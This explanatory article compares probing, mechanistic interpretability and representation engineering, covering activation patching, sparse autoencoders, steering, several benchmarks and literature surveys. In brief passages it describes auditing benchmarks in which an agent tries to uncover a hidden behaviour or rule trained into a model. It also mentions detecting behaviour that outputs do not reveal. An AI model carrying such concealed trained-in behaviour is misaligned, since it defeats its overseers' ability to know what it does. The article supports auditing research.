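# Why rival approaches to interpreting neural networks are rarely tested against each other

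## Probing, mechanistic interpretability and representation engineering

Interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Training produces a huge collection of numbers with no labels. Much of the current work concerns language models, the networks behind AI chatbots. Safety is a large part of the motive, because testing a model's answers shows what it does under that test but not how it reached those answers.

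Researchers who use probing train small classifiers to find out what information a network holds at a given point. Those in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the network's computation, down to the parts that carry it out. Representation engineers look for patterns of activity that correspond to high-level concepts such as honesty, then alter those patterns to change what the model does. All three groups study the same models with overlapping tools, but they seldom run tests that could show one approach works worse than another.

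### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds to the vector at every position. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information already at that position. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next.

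An activation, written *h* below, is the vector a network computes at one layer for one token. Its individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models encode many more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts must share those numbers.

For this reason researchers mostly look for directions, which are patterns across all the numbers in an activation. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to a direction. If it does, the dot product of the direction with an activation (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's output towards the concept. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful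 approximation that holds in some settings. Linear methods have worked for many concepts, but researchers have also found features that no single direction captures.

### Probing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. That is the example concept Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, use to illustrate how they generate data for their benchmark of methods for detecting concepts and steering models. A probe needs labelled examples, and Wu and colleagues make 144 for each concept. For the positive half, another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, answers ordinary instructions in a way that works the concept in. The negative half consists of ordinary responses from the model under study. The researcher runs all these texts through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier on them:

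probability that the concept is present = sigmoid(*w* · *h*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the model itself. The result is a detector that gives every token a score.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes of this kind for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They used the probes to ask whether a given part of the model contains any information about a given factor. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, their probes misclassified 99% of photographs at the input and 31% at the deepest layer they measured. Each layer can only use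 information about the photograph that was already in the layer before it, so the probes improve with depth because the information becomes easier for a simple classifier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion stored as raw computer code, which contains the same information as the picture but doesn't help a person who needs to recognize the danger.

The same paper reports that, on a small network for reading handwritten digits, probes attached to untrained layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. The random layers had made the digits easier to separate without having learned anything about them. An accurate probe therefore shows that a linear classifier can find the information, but not that the network uses it, a limit that Naseem (2026) also stresses in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*.

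### Representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named this approach and described it as top-down. It takes whole patterns of activity as the basic unit, rather than neurons and the connections between them, much as some cognitive neuroscientists study populations of brain cells. Its two tasks are to read a concept from the activations and to control that concept.

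Their own reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), has three steps. The researcher first puts each text in a prompt that asks the model how much of a given concept the text contains. The researcher then records the model's activations, usually at the last token, just before the model would answer. Finally, the researcher pairs up the activations, takes the difference within each pair, and finds the single direction along which those differences vary most. LAT typically needs only 5 to 128 texts, without labels.

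With labels there is a simpler option, which Zou and colleagues mention and later researchers have used widely. Difference-in-means, or DiffMean, is a subtraction:

*w* = average *h* on examples with the concept − average *h* on examples without it

If each activation had only two numbers, and texts about the bridge averaged (4, 1) while other texts averaged (1, 1), then *w* would be (3, 0), and a new activation would score highly when its first number was large. DiffMean computes *w* without training. A probe trained on the same examples may arrive at a different direction, because training also depends on how widely the activations scatter around each average, which DiffMean ignores.

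To control the concept, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

This is called steering. In the two-number example, adding *w* once to a typical bridge-free activation moves it exactly to the bridge average, and the later layers then process it as though the text had been about the bridge. The multiplier α needs tuning, because when Wu and colleagues raised it, the responses followed the user's instruction less and less well, whichever method had supplied the direction. A negative α suppresses the concept, and a related operation removes the part of the activation that lies along *w*. Zou and colleagues built these tools for safety purposes. They wanted to know whether a model represents something like honesty in a form that people can monitor and adjust. They regarded successful control as stronger evidence than successful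 reading, because control shows that the direction has an effect.

### Mechanistic interpretability

A probe and a DiffMean vector both begin with a concept that the researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins with none. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on activations from a large body of unlabelled text. An encoder *E* turns each activation into a much longer list, *z*, and a decoder *D* rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard form, training minimises

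‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *z* = *E*(*h*)

The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The right-hand term penalises large entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry in *z* is a feature with its own direction in activation space, and only a few are active for any one token. Wu and colleagues tested SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 features, taken from GemmaScope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

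SAE features come without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and usually have a language model describe what those passages share. Someone looking for a Golden Gate Bridge feature then searches the descriptions, but may not find one because the SAE has no such feature or because its label is poor. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels tend to focus on particular words and miss broader ideas. Features can also absorb one another, so a feature for bridges in general might stay inactive on a text about the Golden Gate because a narrower feature activates instead. However, SAEs can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

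A list of features does not yet explain a model's behaviour. To explain it, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of the model's components, and of the connections between them, that carry out particular tasks. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods, uses the version "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary".

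The main tool for finding the responsible components is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which goes like this for the apple sentence:

1. Write a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. If Mary gives the apple and everything else stays the same, the right continuation becomes "John". The original is the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt.
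2. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. Note the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which should be positive.
3. Run the corrupted prompt and note the same difference. It should now be negative.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last token, with the value saved from the clean run. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
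5. See how far the answer has moved back towards "Mary".
6. Repeat for every head, layer or position of interest.

For step 5, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, gives the share of the behaviour that a patch restores as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted one and 0 after the patch, that one activation has restored half of the behaviour. The result depends on the measure used, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer.

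Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run. This tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, whereas copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how either test can mislead when used alone. Restoring one head does nothing if the model needs two together, and breaking one does nothing if either is enough, so in each case both heads look unimportant. Wang and colleagues found an example of the second case in GPT-2 small. When they disabled the heads that normally supply the name, backup heads took over part of the job.

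Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Both versions of the apple sentence are in English and set in a store, so any component that processes those facts computes much the same thing in both runs, and patching misses it. Similarly, patching between "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of" and "The Brooklyn Bridge is in the city of" would find the components that identify the bridge but miss those that recognise a question about location.

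Wang and colleagues used a refinement that patches single paths between components to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. This gives a causal account of one behaviour in one model, based on sentences built from 15 templates, in matched versions with and without the information the task requires.

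### Where the methods overlap

The approaches overlap more than their names suggest. A probe's weight vector is a direction, so a researcher can add it to the activations to steer the model, as Wu and colleagues do. They also use SAE features as detectors. The score for a feature is σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ is a threshold function and *b* a constant. This is the same formula as a probe's, but the weights are learned from unlabelled text. *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe's (2024) history of how two separate interpretability communities formed, therefore classifies SAEs as unsupervised linear probes. Sharing a formula does not make the directions interchangeable, however. Zou and colleagues caution that what works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it. This is to be expected, because a direction can separate two sets of examples very well even if the model's later layers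 do not respond to it.

Researchers now choose among these tools mostly according to the task. Barez and colleagues describe probes as among the most widely used tools within mechanistic interpretability, used to find which layer holds a kind of information and to detect behaviour that a model's outputs do not reveal. They see SAEs as suited to exploring which features exist, but consider probes and other supervised methods more direct when the researcher can already name the concept. Circuit methods remain resource-intensive, and most explain the choice of a single token, so they largely cannot explain behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. Naseem's survey lists probing, SAEs, patching and representation engineering as techniques of mechanistic interpretability, and notes that researchers often combine them, for instance by finding features with an SAE and then patching to learn which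 circuits use them.

Some practical goals need no interpretability. Someone who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can ask it to. Wu and colleagues include this option in their benchmark by having a language model write a prompt, which they place before the user's instruction. For detection, they ask a language model to rate from 0 to 2 how far a passage contains the concept. Prompting is a black-box method because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Probes, steering, SAEs and patching are white-box methods, which require access to the model's internals. The other common route is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. It changes the model's weights, or a small set of added ones, without requiring a theory of what any of them do.

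## Whether the three approaches are rivals

Sharing tools does not make the three approaches competitors. They could be rival theories that make incompatible claims about how networks work, so that evidence for one counts against another. They could be rival tools for the same job, in which case one could work better without refuting anyone's theory. Or they could serve different purposes, like radiology and blood chemistry in a hospital, where doctors have no reason to ask which is better. In that case, the shortage of tests between them needs little explanation.

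### Are they paradigms?

Researchers who discuss the state of the field often borrow the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* described how sciences change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, he used the word in two senses. The broad sense covers everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, values, instruments and techniques. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, which is research that others use as a model for their own, as astronomers did with Ptolemy's calculations of planetary positions. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging solutions.

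Kuhn thought that scientists who share a paradigm rarely test it. They use it to solve puzzles, and they explain away awkward results for as long as they can. Scientists with different paradigms judge work against different exemplars, which can leave them with no common standard for comparing it, a problem Kuhn called incommensurability. Before a field has its first paradigm, competing schools argue over fundamentals until one of them solves a shared problem so impressively that members of the other schools join it.

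Each of the three approaches has some claim to be a paradigm in the narrow sense. Circuit researchers have the GPT-2 small circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. Probing researchers have a series of studies from 2016 to 2019 that extracted properties such as sentence length and syntactic category from a network's layers. Representation engineers have Zou and colleagues' demonstrations of reading a concept and then controlling it. Their claim to be paradigms in the broad sense is weak, because all three groups treat activations as their main evidence, mostly look for directions in them, and combine one another's techniques within a single project. They look more like Kuhn's competing schools, or like neighbouring specialties. In his late work, Kuhn compared specialties to species, which branch off and grow apart as each develops its own vocabulary, whereas the communities in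 interpretability formed separately and then met.

### Two communities and four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research must identify causal mechanisms inside the model that help turn an input into an output. In their example, a model given "ABABA" can predict "B" because some attention heads search for an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that came after it. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. An ordinary probing study makes no causal claim, so it is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who wrote it. Jacob Andreas,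 a language researcher, suggested on Twitter that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network".

The cultural meanings grew out of what Saphra and Wiegreffe call a historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study and development of software for human language, were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016, and probing became one of their standard tools. They came to distrust it because some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, so they added control baselines and restricted the complexity of probes.

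Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish the tracing of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification and were then heavily criticised. The programme was new in computer vision, but when it moved to language models in 2021, researchers in that field were already relating behaviour to neurons, attention heads and layers. The newcomers mostly shared their work on blogs and forums, and many NLP researchers did not know they existed. The boundary the newcomers drew was hard to defend on technical grounds. For example, a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not apply that label to the paper he credited with the technique.

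By 2023 NLP researchers were complaining in public. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who had written a review of the probing literature, welcomed Zou and colleagues' representation engineering paper as important, but objected that it ignored much of what other researchers had published on the subject over the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the neglected work included direct precedents and improved baselines. The baselines matter most, because a new method looks better than it is when the comparison leaves out its strongest existing competitor. Saphra and Wiegreffe list this as a complaint about the mechanistic community, even though Zou and colleagues had presented their approach as an alternative to studying neurons and circuits, so NLP researchers evidently saw the two newer approaches as much alike.

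Relations have improved since. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an account of the field, credits the clash with starting a productive dialogue, and Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, describe once scattered communities as increasingly converging under the mechanistic label. Still, the approaches' separate development is no evidence that they answer different questions, because nobody deliberately divided the work between them.

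### The argument that they compete

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the representation engineering paper, and Laura Hiscott argue that research should shift from mechanistic interpretability to approaches that start with patterns across many neurons. They describe neural networks as complex systems, whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak interactions. They compare interpreting these networks to forecasting the weather, which meteorologists do without tracking molecules.

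They also argue from compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a paragraph. If an explanation that short were adequate, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

The rest of their case lists disappointing results. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a second dataset. A circuit analysis of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months, and the components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.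 Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should scale down mechanistic work and recommend representation engineering as the promising alternative.

This record is weaker evidence for that choice than it appears. Olah coined "mechanistic" to distance his work from saliency maps, so their failure hardly counts against circuits. The article lists only successes for representation engineering, such as making models more honest and more resistant to attack, and it does not compare the two approaches on a common task. The weather analogy is also limited, because a useful high-level description does not make a low-level one false. For example, it is correct to describe a gas by its temperature and also as moving molecules. The two sides do have a factual disagreement, however, about whether models reason by specific processes that people can grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott call this an assumption,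 and nobody can settle it by analogy.

Sharkey (2025), who works on mechanistic methods, draws nearly the opposite lesson from some of the same disappointments. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues that the field already had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of artificial neural networks as models of the mind. The field took from them the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can spread across many neurons, and that representations can be added on top of one another. Its methods come from the same sources. Neuroscientists were finding the stimuli that excite a given neuron in 1959, and they have long disabled parts of brains to see what stops working.

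Within this paradigm Sharkey identifies two "waves". Researchers in the first, from about 2012 to 2021, showed that networks contain interpretable structure, but they struggled to interpret neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022 with the superposition hypothesis, and its researchers adopted SAEs to address this problem. Sharkey believes the second wave is now in crisis. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, larger SAEs split features that smaller ones treat as single units, and attempts to use SAEs in practice have had mixed results. He proposes parameter decomposition as a possible solution, though he calls the work early. The method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original network, while trying to ensure that any one input needs only a few of them. On this view mechanisms are fundamental and representations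 are a by-product. This is hard to reconcile with representation engineering, which takes representations as its basic unit.

Not all of Sharkey's readers were persuaded. Adam Shai rewrote part of the argument with activations in place of weights to show how little the proposal differed from existing practice. Another commenter, with a background in neuroscience, replied that every experimental science varies things to see what happens, so the shared methods prove little. A third asked why the history left out explainable AI, an older literature that had already discussed many of the same problems. Several thought that people who call the field "pre-paradigmatic" mean that it has no good paradigm. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes a similar view and cites a thought experiment about microprocessors. Engineers understand these chips completely, yet disabling their parts one at a time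 would not reveal how they work. Sharkey concedes that whether the field is pre-paradigmatic is partly subjective. Someone who regards it as a branch of machine learning could reasonably say that it is, and he doubts that the answer should change what researchers do.

This dispute matters less to the question of rivalry than it may seem, because neither view makes the three approaches separate paradigms whose results can't be compared. If Sharkey is right, probing and representation engineering belong to the same paradigm as circuits because they rely on the same ideas about representation, and researchers who share a paradigm should be able to agree on standards. If his critics are right, the approaches are schools without a paradigm, and Kuhn expected such schools to compete over shared problems.

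### The argument that they answer different questions

The best developed case for a division of labour concerns SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. A researcher who wants to detect mentions of dogs, or to make a model less sycophantic, already has the concept, while one who asks what makes people click on a headline is trying to find it. Peng and colleagues note that the prominent negative results on SAEs come from tasks where the concept was already known. They explain that the activation an SAE rebuilds carries less information than the original, which makes detection harder, and that developers have already trained language models to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat at steering.

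In the headline case, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, picked the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses of the form "headlines that mention this get more clicks". More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than with methods that used no SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. In another case, researchers looked inside a model as it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active as soon as the model finished that line, which suggested that the model had already planned its next rhyme, and interventions supported this interpretation.

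An unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and check the hypothesis without the SAE. Detection has no such later check to make up for a feature that misses half its targets.

The distinction is useful, but the approaches still compete. The headline study compared the SAE pipeline with prompting, topic models and word counts, and the SAE pipeline did best. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that SAEs may yet prove useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider problems involving known concepts the most important.

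### An SAE feature as a classifier

Using an SAE feature as a classifier tests both arguments, because it applies a tool built for discovery to a probe's task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising basketball players by name. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help a practitioner who picks the best method on validation data. With plentiful, balanced data, this practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes brought no average gain either. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did not beat ordinary ones when some labels were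 wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation at all.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the SAE probes use every token while ordinary probes saw only the last one. Across 60 datasets, the SAE probes then won 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, that share fell to 8.7%.

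The SAEs tested clearly performed worse as tools, but this is much weaker evidence against the theory that SAE features are the concepts a model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a slight advantage. A good score would not have proved the theory either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built SAEs with either the feature directions or the activation patterns fixed at random values. These scored 0.69 on a classification test, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. On artificial data with known true features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, while still accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

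The experiment also provides evidence about how useful the methods are for discovery. While inspecting SAE features, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and that in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found that ordinary probes could reveal both problems. This is only partial evidence against a special role for SAEs, because by then they knew what to look for. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature also judged grammar considerably better than the ordinary probe did. A fair test of discovery would give each method to people who did not already know about the problems.

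The approaches can therefore be tested against each other on some claims but not others. The easiest claims to test are that one method detects or steers a named concept better than another, and probes, DiffMean vectors, SAE features and prompts can all be compared this way. Claims about discovery can be tested if a referee knows the answer or can check it afterwards. Circuit methods can be compared with one another on which attention heads carry a name to the output, but a probe gives no competing answer, so its success elsewhere would not count against circuit methods. Claims about the right level of description can be tested only when two descriptions predict different results from the same intervention. The argument over where effort should go depends on all these claims, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion in particular needs comparisons on common tasks, which their article does not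 provide.

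## What counts as a head-to-head test and how rare such tests are

Interpretability papers contain many comparisons, but few of them could show that one approach does a job better than another. A head-to-head test is a comparison between methods from different approaches that meets five conditions:

1. **Same question.** The methods must be able to give competing answers, which a probe and a circuit usually cannot.
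2. **Same models.** A method may do well on one model and badly on another.
3. **Comparable information and effort.** This covers labelled examples, computing time and tuning. Access to the model's internals may differ if the purpose is to find out whether that access helps.
4. **One scoring rule, fixed in advance.** Otherwise the organisers can choose, after seeing the results, the score that favours their preferred method.
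5. **Any entrant could lose.** The tasks must be neither trivial nor impossible, a meaningless method must not score well, and the organisers must be willing to publish any outcome.

Small departures from these conditions can matter, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed when they let SAE probes use more tokens than ordinary ones.

Most papers that introduce a method include a table comparing it with a few existing ones. Such a table can meet all five conditions but often does not, because the inventors choose the competing methods and the metric, and usually know their own method best. They also have little reason to publish a table in which it does worse. A benchmark within one approach can be much fairer, but it compares only versions of that approach, so it cannot show whether a different approach would do better.

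A reproduction study repeats an earlier experiment to see whether the result holds up, and it need not involve a rival method. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. This is a good way to settle the scoring rule and ensure that either side can lose. But the researchers need not favor rival methods, since two SAE researchers could collaborate this way on a question about SAEs alone. A neutral team can also run a head-to-head test without any such agreement.

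### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) came close to a head-to-head test of all three approaches. Its 29 tasks cover English grammar. In one, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method used 400 training examples per task to find one direction that captures the difference between the two sentences, in this case whether the subject is singular or plural.

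To test a direction *a*, scaled to length one, Arora and colleagues ran the model on the first sentence and swapped in the second sentence's value along that direction, leaving the rest of the activation alone:

*h*′ = *h*₁ + (*h*₂ · *a* − *h*₁ · *a*)*a*

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations from the two sentences. If the model relies on that direction, it should switch from "is" to "are". The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the swap changes the odds. If the model favoured "is" by 8 to 1 before the swap and "are" by 2 to 1 afterwards, the score is log(8 × 2), or about 2.8. A swap with no effect scores 0.

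The seven methods included a linear probe, DiffMean, a random direction and distributed alignment search (DAS). Arora and colleagues loosely place the work behind DAS within mechanistic interpretability. DAS adjusts its direction until the swap makes the model produce the other continuation. The rest learn only from activations, in some cases with labels, and not from how the model responds to a swap.

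On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS scored 9.95, the probe 3.42, DiffMean 2.91 and the random direction 0.01. Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS could force almost any output, so they added a control in which they replaced "is" and "are" with the unrelated words "dog" and "give", then trained and tested each method again. The model has no mechanism that links singular subjects to "dog", so success on this task shows the method's flexibility. Selectivity is the original score minus the control score. The probe had the highest selectivity at 3.79, followed by DiffMean at 2.85 and DAS at 2.48. The probe also ranked first in every other model with at least 160 million parameters.

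The two scores therefore favour different methods, and which score matters depends on the goal. Someone who wants to control a model can train on its outputs, as DAS does, and has good reason to prefer the method with the largest effect. For someone who wants to know what the model already uses, DAS's success with "dog" and "give" is a reason for caution. The methods had unequal information, mainly in DAS's favour, although for most model sizes Arora and colleagues also reported the better of two probes trained with different settings. A method could still do badly with access to the labels, as linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, did when it barely beat the random direction. The test compared only single directions, so it could not include a circuit of attention heads.

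### How six benchmarks meet the conditions

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) kept information and effort about as equal as possible. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data in the same order, and scored them on eight measures. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together, did best on five of the eight, though it was slightly worse than some others at the usual target of rebuilding activations accurately from few features. Its lead in removing an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, appeared in a model with 2 billion parameters but not in one with 160 million.

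Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. They also report that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which a ranking of SAEs alone would not reveal. CE-Bench (*Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, 2025), another SAE-only benchmark, produces results that correlate at over 0.7 with SAEBench's. Despite this agreement, both benchmarks could correctly identify the best SAE without showing that a probe does the job better.

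Four other benchmarks appear in the table below. According to Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, MIB gave researchers a way to compare methods for finding circuits and methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, which both areas had lacked. AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, tests detection and steering. In AuditBench and Pando, an AI agent uses different tools to try to work out a behaviour or rule that researchers trained into a model.

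| Benchmark | What competes | Which conditions it meets |
|---|---|---|
| CausalGym | A probe, DiffMean, DAS and simple baselines | Same question and models, and any entrant can lose; information is unequal and two scores give different winners |
| SAEBench | Seven SAE designs | Same models, with equal information and effort; there is no single score and only one approach takes part |
| MIB | Mainly mechanistic methods | Same question, models and score within each of its two parts; it offers little contest between approaches |
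| AxBench | Probes, DiffMean, SAEs, prompting and fine-tuning | Every condition except comparable information, because standard SAEs do not use the labelled examples that probes and DiffMean learn from |
| AuditBench | White-box and black-box tools | Same question, models and score, and any tool can lose; effort is comparable only if the agent uses each tool equally well |
| Pando | White-box and black-box tools | Broadly all five, since each tool adds to the same few labelled examples; it mainly tests whether access to internals helps |

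None of the six is a clean test between all three approaches. AxBench and CausalGym come closest, but each gives some methods information that others lack. Their results are still useful, though a method may lose partly because it had less information.

### What surveys of the literature have counted

Literature surveys have counted something broader than head-to-head tests. One survey covers genomics, where researchers train networks to predict, for example, which proteins will bind to a stretch of DNA. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) searched Web of Science and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that applied interpretability methods to such problems. They had a language model extract how each paper used and checked its methods. One author checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of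 the time.

Of the papers reviewed, 86% used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to judge the explanations, and fewer than 3% ran laboratory experiments to check them. Most showed only one to three cases in which an explanation matched known biology, usually without reporting whether other cases had failed.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the choice of method matters by applying five methods to three genomic models. The models predicted whether each of five proteins would bind to a DNA sequence, and each method scored how much every position in the sequence contributed to the prediction. The methods' rankings of the positions had little in common, with an average rank correlation of 0.37 for the most similar pair and about zero for another pair. The methods agreed more on the 20 highest-scoring positions, where the closest pair shared about 13. A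 biologist who used only one method could therefore have reached a different conclusion by choosing another.

The researchers also had experimentally confirmed binding sites for more than 88,000 sequences, so they could check whether each method was right, not just whether the methods agreed. All five methods usually found much of the site for one protein with a long, distinctive binding pattern, but they almost always missed it for two others. They probably missed it because the models or the methods had picked up the general chemical make-up of the surrounding DNA rather than the specific pattern.

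One of the five methods measures how pairs of positions depend on each other, so Zhou and colleagues averaged its results to score each position. That method did worst on one of the proteins, which may be partly because of the averaging. More importantly, the survey's search terms included saliency and attention but not probes, SAEs or circuits, and the five methods tested do not come from the three approaches. The study documents a habit in a neighbouring field and the problems it can cause, but does not measure how often language model researchers do the same.

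*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining AI systems. One in three supported the method only with anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested it with users. A fair comparison requires measurements, but a paper that reports them may have measured only its own method.

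A newer survey seems to contradict the idea that comparisons are rare. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 74% of the papers claimed to compare their work with existing interpretability methods, as did 64% of 108 papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a major conference on language processing.

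These figures probably differ from the 86% in genomics because about 77% of the conference papers proposed a new method. A new method has to be shown to improve on an existing one, whereas a biologist usually wants an existing tool to explain a result. The 74% also includes any comparison, such as a new SAE against an older one. About half of the papers concerned models built to be interpretable from the start, which are outside the three approaches. The survey recorded the claims made in papers and did not assess whether the comparisons were fair. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 88% of them, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but comparisons of some kind are clearly common.

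The most relevant count for language models covers only their knowledge of syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on the topic, published up to July 2025. It classed 140 as mechanistic, and these used more than 80 methods. Many also used probes, so researchers often combine approaches. Graichen and colleagues tried to combine the mechanistic findings, but once they split them by method and grammatical topic, the groups were too small and too varied to compare.

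Only 42 of the 337 articles used a benchmark, and most of those used BLiMP, which tests how well models handle grammar rather than how well methods explain models. About 85% of the probing studies recovered syntactic information, and 79% of the mechanistic papers reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. These rates may be high because models know a lot of syntax, because journals favour positive findings, or both. Whatever the reason, when most studies of both kinds report positive results, readers can learn little from them about which method is better.

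### Whether "rarely" still holds

None of these surveys recorded whether the methods compared came from different approaches, had access to similar information, or were judged by a score their developers had not chosen. Counting papers also gives a small baseline table the same weight as a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. Citation studies such as *From Insights to Actions* (2024) measure how much interpretability research influences other work, not how often its methods are tested against each other.

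Repeating the genomic survey for language models would be difficult because many people who study related topics do not use the label "mechanistic interpretability". A Web of Science search for that term, done for *Unboxing the Black Box*, found only 24 papers.

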